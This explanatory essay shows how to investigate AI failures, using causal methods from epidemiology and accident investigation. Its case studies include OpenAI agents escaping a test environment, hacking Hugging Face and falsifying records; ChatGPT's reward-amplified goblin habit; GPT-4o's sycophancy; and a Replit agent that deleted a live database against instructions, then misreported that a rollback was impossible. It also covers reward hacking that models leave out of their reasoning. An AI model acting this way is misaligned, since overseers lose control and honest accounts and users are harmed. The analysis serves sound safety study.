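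The distinction matters because labelling outside text more clearly would help with the first error but perhaps not the second. The boundaries between the groups are less important. Moving a shutdown instruction from the user's message to the system prompt changes it from a contextual factor to a system factor, and Ezell and colleagues accept that some conditions fit both groups.

As at Three Mile Island, investigators also need to know how often a condition was present when nothing went wrong. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs by default for an initial period, which would also preserve the ordinary runs needed for this comparison. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing, which would make the comparison impossible for them. Developers should also record the exact model version and settings so that investigators with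 access to the model can rerun it.

### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks left the environment they were permitted to use and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The company's technical report contains three comparisons that are relevant to the cause.

| Comparison | Result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that no model had ever solved, and all other tasks | Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task with one another | Association |
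| Longer and shorter limits on reasoning | Agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the discussions | Association, across limits that OpenAI set |
| The setup used in OpenAI's products, and the one used for research | Agents broke into systems over 100 times less often with the product setup | Experiment, after the incident |

The first ratio comes from two figures. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, but that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. If the agents discussed D tasks in all, they discussed 0.93D of the 198 unsolved tasks and 0.07D of the other 700. The relative risk is:

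(0.93D/198) / (0.07D/700) = 47

D cancels, so the ratio does not depend on how many tasks the agents discussed.

An association this strong is hard to attribute to chance or a minor confounder. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the people who built the test suspected some tasks were impossible, and that OpenAI's models reached the same conclusion, which appears to have led them to cheat. But OpenAI did not assign difficulty at random. Agents also spend longer on hard tasks, which gives them more time to come across the discussions. Once one agent had raised a task, others may have joined in, so the discussed tasks can't be treated as independent cases. The ratio also describes what the agents discussed, not which agents left the permitted environment.

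The comparison of reasoning limits is closer to an experiment because OpenAI, rather than the agents, set the limits. It would be a fair test if agents at every limit had the same mix of tasks and the same chance of finding earlier messages. Even then, it would not show whether longer reasoning changed what the agents decided or only gave them more opportunities.

Researchers could test the first explanation directly by giving some agents, chosen at random, an accepted way to report that a task cannot be solved. If impossible tasks cause the behaviour, those agents should leave the environment less often than the others.

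OpenAI's later experiment did change the conditions deliberately. A relative risk of 100 gives an excess fraction of 99 per cent, so under the test's conditions, the product setup would have prevented nearly all the break-ins that happened with the research setup. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI says only that the rate "can" fall this far. OpenAI attributes the fall to the ChatGPT setup in one passage of its report and to the setup for Codex, its coding agent, in another. Each setup combines a system prompt with other software, so the experiment does not show which part made the difference. It also compared setups rather than models, so it cannot measure what training contributed.

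The experiment also does not make the unsolved tasks less important. If agents broke out only when they had both an impossible task and a system prompt that did little to discourage breaking out, removing either condition would have prevented the incident. Each condition could then account for nearly all the failures, just as smoking and asbestos can both be causes of the same lung cancer.

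## ChatGPT's goblins and flattery: tracing a habit to training

Changing an agent's instructions can show how much the instructions matter, but it doesn't change the model's training. Retraining a large model to test one suspicion is slow and expensive, so investigators usually start with records of past training. OpenAI has published two investigations of this kind, one into ChatGPT's mostly funny habit of mentioning goblins and one into flattery serious enough that the company withdrew an update within days.

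In November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1, OpenAI first clearly saw ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users had complained that ChatGPT was oddly familiar with them. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in a check of the model's verbal tics. They found that use of "goblin" had risen 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" 52 per cent. Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and the company began looking for a cause.

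### Two-thirds of the goblins came from one personality

ChatGPT users could choose from several personalities, including one called Nerdy. Choosing it added a system prompt that told the model to be a playful, wise and nerdy mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin". If ChatGPT wrote R responses containing M mentions in all, the rates were:

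- Nerdy: 0.667M / 0.025R = 26.7 × M/R
- everything else: 0.333M / 0.975R = 0.342 × M/R

Dividing the first rate by the second gives a relative risk of about 78.

OpenAI reasoned that if the model were just following an internet trend, the goblins would have been spread more evenly. But the trend could still be part of the explanation. Ace Linguist (2026), a language blog, notes that Tumblr and Reddit users often call themselves goblins, and a model that had picked up this slang would probably use it most when told to be playful. The ratio is good evidence of the prompt's effect, but it does not show why the model chose goblins over some other joke.

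Users also chose the personality, and people who like a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games. Cornfield's argument about smoking applies here. To explain the whole ratio, conversations about fantasy would have to be at least 78 times as common under Nerdy as elsewhere. That would be impossible if one in 50 of the other conversations was about fantasy, because the share under Nerdy would have to exceed 100%. OpenAI could test this directly by rerunning the same user messages with and without the Nerdy prompt.

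### Comparing answers to the same task

OpenAI suspected that something in training was amplifying the habit. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes responses to a task, *reward signals* score them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI had designed one reward signal to encourage the Nerdy style.

OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to help compare training responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. Matching by task prevents one kind of confounding, in which a request for a fairy tale, for example, might lead to both goblins and high scores for playfulness even if the goblins did nothing to raise the scores. The Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the responses with either word in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

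This percentage is a share of datasets, not of individual comparisons, and it does not show how much higher the creature responses scored. If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward, those responses would score higher in about half the datasets by chance. A figure of 76.2 per cent requires at least 21 datasets, with creature responses scoring higher in 16 of them. If the datasets were independent, chance would produce a result at least that high about once in 75 tries, and less often with more datasets. OpenAI picked out the Nerdy reward from among several, which makes a coincidence more likely, but the production figures had already given it a reason to suspect this one.

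The reward may have favoured something that tends to accompany goblins, such as jokes, rather than the word itself. Researchers could test this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in each response and scoring it again. The answer would matter more for repairing the reward than for explaining the habit, because training tends to reinforce all of a high-scoring response, including words that didn't raise the score.

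### Why goblins also appeared without the prompt

OpenAI used the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblins also appeared in conversations without it. To see whether the habit was spreading, the company tracked goblin mentions during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, so OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

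Transfer would produce a parallel rise, but so would anything else in training that made the whole model mention goblins more often. Figures from ChatGPT's use further complicate the explanation. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports, from OpenAI's chart, how much goblin mentions changed for each personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
|---|---|
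| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | Fell |

Mentions became about 40 times as common under Nerdy but only 1.6 times as common under Default. The two sets of figures measure different things, since one follows a model through training and the other compares two finished models in conversations with the public. Still, the habit does not seem to have spread evenly, and it grew most under the personalities that sound most playful. This could be because the habit transferred more readily to prompts similar to Nerdy's, or because GPT-5.4 became better at being playful on request.

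### A comparison group that had the same training

Conversations without the Nerdy prompt are a reasonable comparison group for measuring the prompt's effect but a poor one for measuring the reward's, because the reward had changed the model that wrote them. The figures below are invented.

| Goblin mentions per 100,000 responses | Before training with the reward | After it |
|---|---|---|
| With the Nerdy prompt | 40 | 400 |
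| Without it | 2 | 20 |

Training made goblin mentions ten times as common in both rows. But the relative risk for the prompt is 20 both before and after training, so an investigator who looked only at that ratio would conclude that the reward had done nothing. The investigator would also be wrong to treat the final rate of 20 without the prompt as a background rate, because the reward caused 18 of those 20 mentions. Together, the prompt and the reward multiplied mentions by 200 (400 divided by 2), but comparing the finished model with and without the prompt reveals only a twentyfold difference.

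John Snow would have had the same trouble if he had compared the two water companies before Lambeth moved its intake, when both supplied contaminated water.

The real ratio of 78 is therefore too low to measure the Nerdy project's full effect. If the reward had raised mentions in all other conversations by 64 per cent, the increase under Default, Nerdy's rate would be about 128 times the rate before that increase (78 × 1.64).

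### Retiring Nerdy, and the return of the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. This was a dechallenge, but it withdrew only the prompt, and the model still had whatever habits it had learned in training.

The dechallenge also helps test whether the goblins came from the kind of users who chose Nerdy. If those users had caused the mentions by talking about fantasy, they would have kept doing so under another personality, and the total would hardly have changed. If Nerdy's prompt was responsible, the responses it used to shape should have mentioned goblins only as often as other responses did, and total mentions should have dropped by about 66 per cent. A drop close to that size would be much stronger evidence than a drop of any size, because few other explanations would predict it.

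OpenAI then began testing GPT-5.5, and its staff immediately noticed that the model talked about goblins. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had started before the company found the cause.

| Model | Nerdy prompt available | Possible influence from training | Goblin mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, before mid-March | Yes | Yes | High |
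| GPT-5.4, after mid-March | No | Yes | Dropped |
| GPT-5.5 | No | Yes | Rose again |

The first two rows differ in the prompt, so they show its effect. The third row shows that a model can have the habit without the prompt. These results would have seemed contradictory to someone who treated "the Nerdy personality" as a single exposure, because the dechallenge suggests that Nerdy caused the habit, while GPT-5.5 seems to show that it didn't.

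OpenAI attributes the goblins' return to the reuse of model responses in training. After reinforcement learning, developers often reuse a model's responses in *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate examples. If the reward has made goblins more common, more of the examples contain them, and the next model learns to mention them even if nobody rewards it. The company found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

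Unlike a statin, which leaves a patient's body over time, a file of training examples has the same effect on a model trained a year later. If that model's responses go into the next set of examples, the effect can grow.

GPT-5.5 also differed from GPT-5.4 in many other ways, so its mentions of goblins are weaker evidence about the reward than the March drop is about the prompt. The habit could have spread through the goblins found in its training data, but people write about goblins too, so finding them there doesn't show that they came from the Nerdy reward.

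### When the habit began

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins probably began before the Nerdy personality. Fortune (2025) reported the launch of ChatGPT's preset personalities, including Nerd, on 7 August 2025. Ace Linguist found regular mentions of goblins and gremlins in the blogger's own chats from late March, more than four months earlier. This evidence comes from one person's chats, and OpenAI could have begun training the personality some time before releasing it. Still, OpenAI accepts that the habit may have started before November.

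If so, the reward did not create the first goblins, but it could still have made them much more common later. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already produces at least occasionally, so we would expect a small background rate at the start.

Outsiders who tried to test GPT-5.5 had much less evidence to work with. The LessWrong post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes asking each of five GPT models ten times what it would discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure. Without a system prompt, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once, and the other three, including GPT-5.5, never did. The post treats this and similar tests as evidence against a cause in reinforcement learning. But ten runs without a goblin are compatible with a true rate as high as about 26 per cent. Short questions may also fail to trigger a habit that depends on context.

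OpenAI dealt with the goblins in GPT-5.5's version of Codex by adding an instruction not to mention them unless they were clearly relevant. It also published a command that removes the instruction, so anyone can run the same tasks with and without it. This comparison would test only whether the instruction suppresses the habit. The model could still have the habit even if it rarely mentioned goblins with the instruction in place.

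### What retraining would add

The missing comparison is between two models that differ only in the suspected reward. Researchers would continue training two copies of the same partly trained model with identical tasks and settings, but leave the Nerdy reward out of one. They would then count mentions of goblins in both models' responses to ordinary messages without the Nerdy prompt. Several runs of each kind would be better, because chance can make even two runs with the same reward turn out differently.

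Researchers would also need to test the effect of the data separately. If both copies learned from old responses that often mentioned goblins, both might mention them often, and the reward would appear to matter less than it had. Researchers could train four versions, with and without the reward and with and without the creature examples. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, which is sensible if the aim is to get rid of goblins. But if later models mention fewer of them, nobody will be able to tell which change caused the drop, because filtering creature words out of the examples should reduce goblins even if the Nerdy reward had nothing to do with them.

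In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed that this sort of habit can spread from one system prompt to others in small models. They trained models on examples that mentioned goblins, always with the same system prompt, and then tested them with other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Alibaba's Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56 per cent of responses under that prompt and 39 per cent under others. When training also penalised the model for departing from its original behaviour when it had no system prompt, the rate under other prompts fell to 4.5 per cent and the rate under the training prompt rose slightly.

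How far the habit spread depended on the training prompt. When Zhao and colleagues trained it under a prompt called Playful Mentor, which sounds a lot like Nerdy, it mostly stayed there, with a rate 62 percentage points higher than under other prompts. That does not contradict OpenAI's account, because a tenfold rise from 1 mention in 10,000 responses to 10 in 10,000 is only 0.09 percentage points.

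These goblin experiments used imitation rather than rewards. In a separate experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning on coding tasks with a grader that the model could fool. After training, the model cheated in about 50 per cent of its responses under the training prompt and about 54 per cent under a prompt that forbade cheating. It had never cheated under either prompt before training. Rewards given under one prompt can therefore change behaviour under another, but this experiment did not test whether the Nerdy reward did so in ChatGPT.

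The evidence justifies saying that the Nerdy prompt made GPT-5.4 mention goblins far more often. The Nerdy reward probably amplified an existing habit and helped spread it to conversations without the prompt. It is unknown how many of GPT-5.5's goblin mentions came from that reward.

### The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

A year earlier, ChatGPT had developed a more worrying habit, flattery, which had a simpler history. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Late on Sunday 27 April the company changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

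The rollback was a dechallenge of the whole update. It is better evidence about training than the retirement of Nerdy because it replaced the trained model as well as its instructions. The flattery had appeared with the update, and OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. But because the system prompt also changed, any improvement on Monday could have come from the new instructions or from the older model as it reached more users.

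OpenAI's checks before launch included no test for flattery, so the company had no measured rate from before the update to compare with a later one. With both versions saved, researchers could still make the comparison by giving each version the same messages under the same system prompt and asking people to rate the responses without knowing which version wrote them. This would also be a rechallenge, like giving a patient a second dose of a suspect drug, but it need not expose anyone to harm.

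The evidence is good enough to blame the update, but not any one part of it. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later it was less definite, saying that the update had combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data, among others, and that each "may have played a part".

One change was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings had probably increased flattery further because people sometimes prefer agreement. This mechanism is plausible, but OpenAI published no experiment testing it. It had even less evidence about memory, which made flattery worse in some cases but was not known to do so in general. Willison (2025), in *Expanding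 on what we missed with sycophancy*, likened the account to a good report on a service outage and noted that memory was not definitively the cause.

### Separating changes that arrived together

OpenAI had tested the changes separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial. But none of the tests measured flattery, so a single change, rather than the combination, could have caused the whole problem. Small trials with users might even have favoured that change, because the people who tried the new version seemed to like it.

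A doctor who stops several drugs at once has the same difficulty telling which one was responsible, but OpenAI can make versions of a model with some of the changes and not others. Three changes give eight possible combinations. The rates here are invented.

| Version | Flattering responses |
|---|---|
| None of the changes | 5% |
| Feedback reward only | 6% |
| Memory only | 6% |
| Fresher data only | 6% |
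| All three | 30% |
| All except the feedback reward | 7% |
| All except memory | 28% |
| All except fresher data | 29% |

A rollback compares only the first version with the one that has all three changes. Testing each change alone would show that no single one does much, so they must act in combination. The last three rows are needed to identify the feedback reward as the most important change. It does little alone, but combined with either of the others it produces nearly all the flattery.

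OpenAI would not have to train these versions from scratch, because its updates to GPT-4o changed only the later stages of training. But testing every combination of changes soon becomes impractical, since ten changes would need 1,024 versions. Leaving out one change at a time would need only ten versions besides the full update, but it can miss a cause. If the feedback reward and memory were each enough to make the model flatter people, removing either one would leave the flattery in place, and both would look harmless.

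## Interviewing operators and asking models why they failed

Retraining a model to test one suspicion can take weeks, but asking it why it failed takes seconds. Accident investigators also question the people involved, and psychologists have measured which of their answers are reliable. Some of those findings apply to AI models, although a model produces its account of a failure through a very different process from human memory.

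### How investigators interview people

The psychologists Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher (not the statistician) developed the *cognitive interview* in the 1980s to help police question witnesses. The interviewer first puts the witness at ease and asks her to picture the scene again, including the sounds and how she felt. She then tells the whole story without interruption, including details that seem trivial. The interviewer waits until she has finished before asking open questions about each part. He may also ask her to go through the events backwards, or to describe them from where someone else was standing, because she may then remember details she missed the first time.

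Across 42 studies with nearly 2,500 interviewees, the cognitive interview produced many more correct details than ordinary interviews and slightly more incorrect ones. About 85 per cent of its details were correct, compared with 82 per cent in ordinary interviews. At those rates, if an ordinary interview yielded 50 details and a cognitive interview yielded 75, correct details would rise from 41 to about 64 and errors from 9 to about 11.

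Those studies could count errors because the researchers knew what the witnesses had seen. Real cases are harder to check. In Fisher, Geiselman and Amador's *Field Test of the Cognitive Interview* (1989), seven detectives got 47 per cent more information from victims and witnesses after training than before. That figure measures how much people said, and some of the extra information could have been wrong.

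Similar methods can help witnesses recall more about workplace accidents, but can also make their accounts less accurate. MacLean, Stinson and colleagues (2011), in *Improving workplace incident investigations by enhancing memory recall*, showed 196 people a video of a simulated incident. Those who filled in a report form based on memory research gave more correct details than those who used a standard form, but a smaller share of their details was correct. *The Self-Administered Witness Interview Tool (SAW-IT)* describes another improved form, which also drew out more correct details but did not stop background information from biasing what witnesses recalled. Investigators should therefore avoid sharing their suspicions with witnesses.

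Interviewing a witness twice can help too. Odinot, Memon and colleagues (2013) found in *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?* that people remembered new details in a second cognitive interview. They also made more errors, but the proportion of details that were correct hardly changed, so a detail that first appears in the second interview isn't necessarily invented.

### The critical decision method

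The cognitive interview is mainly for finding out what happened, whereas the *critical decision method* is for finding out how an experienced person understood a situation while making decisions in it. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes how researchers developed the method by interviewing fire commanders.

The interviewer and the commander choose an incident, preferably from the past three months, in which experience made a difference. The commander tells the story from beginning to end, with few interruptions. They build a timeline of what happened and what information was available at each stage. AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from an American health research agency, says the timeline should include physical events, such as alarms, and what the person thought and perceived. Finally, the interviewer goes back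 to each point where someone could have acted differently and asks more specific questions, which Klein and MacGregor call probes. The table applies some of their probes to Three Mile Island, using questions invented for illustration.

| Probe | Question for an operator |
|---|---|
| Cues | What made you think the system had plenty of water? |
| Causal factors | What did you think was making the water level rise? |
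| Goal shifts | When did you start looking for a leak? |
| Analogues | Did this remind you of anything that had happened before? |
| Desired data | What did you want to know that the panel did not show? |
| Hypotheticals | What would you have done if the pipe had been cool? |

Interview probes can uncover knowledge that isn't in any manual. One commander had ordered a crowd to move back because he remembered a billboard that crashed into the street after fire burned through its supports.

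Investigators can check some of the answers against recordings of the process. *The Field Guide* (Dekker, 2017), a handbook on investigating human error, lists both recordings and interviews as sources of data. If an operator says the water level was rising when he cut the flow, a control room chart can confirm it. Nothing can confirm his answer to the hypothetical question, and hindsight bias will affect it because he now knows that the valve was open.

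### What people report badly

People are much less reliable about why they made a choice. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices by judging what would plausibly cause them, much as an onlooker would.

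That conclusion may be too sweeping. Critics reanalysed a related experiment and found signs that people did have some access to the causes of their judgements. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite the stockings experiment have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper who says she chose a pair because it felt softer may be describing her impression correctly, without knowing that the pair's position caused it.

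*Choice-blindness* experiments are harder to dismiss. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On some trials, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, and The Psychologist reports that these explanations were as detailed, confident and emotional as explanations of real choices. A few people mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the face they had rejected had.

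*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) reported similar results with shoppers who tasted jam and smelled tea. They detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the experimenters replaced cinnamon-apple jam with bitter grapefruit.

These people sincerely gave reasons that fitted the result in front of them. An accident investigator should therefore give more weight to an operator's account of what he saw, knew and was trying to do than to his theory of why he did it. The theory may still be right, and the operator may suggest a cause that nobody else would think of.

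### The Replit agent's account of itself

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told it not to change anything without permission, but Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run commands without authorisation and had panicked when database queries came back empty.

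The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, according to his posts quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), but the rollback worked.

The agent's statements need different kinds of checking. A log can show whether it ran the commands, and Lemkin could test the claim about the rollback by trying one. The rollback claim was false but not necessarily a deliberate lie, since the agent may have had no information about Replit's backups. No log could show that the agent had panicked, though. People who delete something important often say they panicked, and a model trained on human writing would probably give that explanation whatever had happened inside it.

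Replit's chief executive said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This safeguard is sensible whether or not the agent's explanation was right.

### Why a later answer is not a memory

When Lemkin asked what had happened, software added his question to the transcript, and the model computed a likely continuation. The transcript would have included the commands and their results, so the model could describe those accurately. It would not have included the internal computation that had made the model likely to issue the commands. An explanation produced this way is a new output based on the transcript, like the reasons people gave for choosing a face after being handed a photo they had not chosen.

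A model may apologise for a mistake even when the record of it is false. *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, describes a conversation in which ChatGPT was told that it had advised a startup the month before to hire a giraffe as chief executive. ChatGPT apologised for the advice, although it had never given it. A model's answers can also change between attempts. Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) points out that a model may describe its own abilities differently each time it is asked the same question.

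However, a model explaining its own failure may have some information that a stranger reading the transcript lacks. If the same model processes the same text again, it repeats much of the original computation, which may include information about why a command was likely. Ordinary training does little to make the model use that information, and it may be lost if the developer has since updated the model or if software has shortened the transcript.

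Sometimes a failure has no full explanation. Suppose the model had a 5 per cent chance of deleting the database from that starting point. An investigator can look for what raised the chance to 5 per cent. But whether the model deleted the database in this particular run depended on a random draw by the sampling software, and no account of the agent's motives can explain that draw.

### What models leave out of their reasoning

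Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which is more like a person thinking aloud than explaining a decision afterwards. Psychologists have found that people forget and invent a lot when they later describe how they did a task, so the reasoning a model writes at the time might also be a better guide than its later explanation. Researchers have tested how complete this written reasoning is.

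Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint could be, for example, a user's remark that they thought a certain answer was right, or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. The researchers looked at cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer, and allowed for switches that would have happened by chance. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent.

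A model's failure to mention a hint is therefore weak evidence that the hint had no effect. Suppose a model mentions a hint 25 per cent of the time when the hint changed its answer and 1 per cent of the time when it did not (the second figure is invented). A mention then has a likelihood ratio of 25 in favour of the hint having changed the answer. No mention has a ratio of 0.75/0.99, or about 0.76, which would lower the probability that the hint changed the answer from 50 per cent to only 43 per cent.

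The omissions were worse when models learned to cheat. Chen and colleagues trained models in six settings where a flaw in the scoring gave wrong answers a high reward. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

Training can also make reasoning less informative by accident. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which it accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Counting shortcuts by reading the reasoning would have overstated how much the penalty helped, because the penalty had changed what the model disclosed. Google gives this as an example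 of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

### Evidence that models know something about themselves

A model's statements about itself can still be informative. In October 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, reported a more direct test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded the pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept, added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 runs with nothing added, it never reported an injected thought.

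Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He put an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. But if Lindsey added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's activity before the word appeared, the model was more likely to answer that it had meant the word and to give a reason. This suggests that the model checks something about its earlier internal activity as well as the text. It also shows that an explanation can be consistent with that activity and still be wrong.

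*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* cautions that such results are suggestive but may have other explanations. An injected concept might make a model more likely to say it has noticed something, even if it has detected nothing. A comment on the essay describes a test meant to avoid this problem, in which the researcher injects a concept into one of five sentences and asks the model which one. A general tendency to answer yes would not help, and guessing would be right a fifth of the time. Larger models did better on this test.

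Models can also describe some of the causes of their choices. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between things such as apartments, using randomly generated weights for features such as natural light and quiet. They then asked the model how much weight it gave each feature. Its answers tracked the weights it had learned, and further training made the answers more accurate. Nisbett and Wilson thought people did badly on this kind of question. But the model's preferences were stable and applied to many choices, whereas an accident investigator usually wants to know about one unusual action.

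Training can also make models more forthcoming about what they did. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to follow each answer with a report listing its instructions and whether it had obeyed them. They rewarded the report only for honesty, so admitting a violation did not lower the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases on average.

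That 4.4 per cent is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If a model misbehaved in 20 per cent of cases, 4.4 per cent would be more than a fifth of its misbehaviour. A confession also mainly covers which instructions the model broke, which is an easier question than why it broke them, as it is for human witnesses. A confession can therefore be accurate without explaining the failure.

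An admission is often more useful than a reassurance. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, chatbots may judge their own confidence badly, but if one reports low confidence, that is a good sign not to trust its answer.

### The limits of the METR and Redwood inquiry

In late July and August 2026, three outside researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July 2026 incident in which agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on about 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

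The investigators could not question the main model, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company's systems, but it also prevented the investigators from rerunning the model with one condition changed. They concluded that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The agents' reasoning supports this conclusion, but the investigators could not test it on the main model.

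Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, too much for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. This publicly available model had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. One agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

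The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it noted that other agents had approved the behaviour and suggested that the first analyst might have made it sound too serious. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific sign that the analysts were lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if they were. They warn that their anecdotes may be too charitable to the agents, or may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

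A human investigator can also come to see events as a witness does, and the critical decision method encourages this up to a point, because investigators need to understand how the situation looked to the person in it. They then have to compare that view with other evidence. A partial remedy for AI analysts would be to have a different model review a sample of transcripts that keep the agents' actions but omit their explanations.

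The investigators estimated that they had records of a little over 90 per cent of the relevant agents' activity on the main message board. They also found that agents had falsified some entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the falsifications they found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Investigators of a human accident can usually assume that the control-room printouts were not deliberately falsified. For AI agents, at least some records should be stored where the agents cannot reach them.

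The agents' reasoning may have been a better guide to their aims than their actions were. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents trying to mislead the automated scoring system did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning, and often stated their aims openly in it. One possible reason is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on models' reasoning. If so, a mistake like Google's accidental penalty could deprive a future investigation of its best evidence.

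### Testing a model's explanation

A model's explanation is most useful when an investigator can turn it into a prediction about reruns. An investigator can't derive a definite prediction from the Replit agent's statement "I panicked", but the agent's explanation also included empty query results. If the empty results contributed to the deletion, the agent should delete the database more often when its queries return nothing than when they return data.

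To test this, Replit could restore the system to its state just before the deletion, using a copy of the database with invented records. It could then run the same agent 200 times with empty query results and 200 times with normal ones. Suppose the agent deleted the database in 14 of the runs with empty results and 2 of the runs with normal ones. The relative risk would be 7, and chance alone would produce a difference this large in that direction less than once in 500 experiments. The agent's explanation would have led the investigators to a real cause, even though the word "panicked" might still be meaningless.

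If the two rates were about the same, the explanation would have failed, however candid it sounded. Before choosing what to test, the investigators should also ask for an explanation many times from the same transcript. If the answers differ, they cannot all describe the main cause, but each may suggest a condition to vary. Consistent answers would not prove the explanation, because the model may give the same plausible story each time.

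A second model can serve as the onlooker did for Nisbett and Wilson. Investigators give it the same transcript and ask why the agent deleted the database. If its suggestions predict the results of the reruns as well as the agent's own do, investigators have no reason to trust the agent's account more than the second model's. Binder and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in *Looking Inward* and found that models could predict their own answers on simple tasks better than other models trained on those answers could. They did not find this advantage on more complex tasks, which are closer to the work of a coding agent.

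The reruns should include conditions that the agent never mentioned. In the Replit case, these might be the wording of the instruction not to change anything, how long ago Lemkin had given it, and whether the agent had access to the live database. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out three-quarters of the hints that had changed its answers, so a list of possible causes taken only from a model's own account could easily omit the real one.

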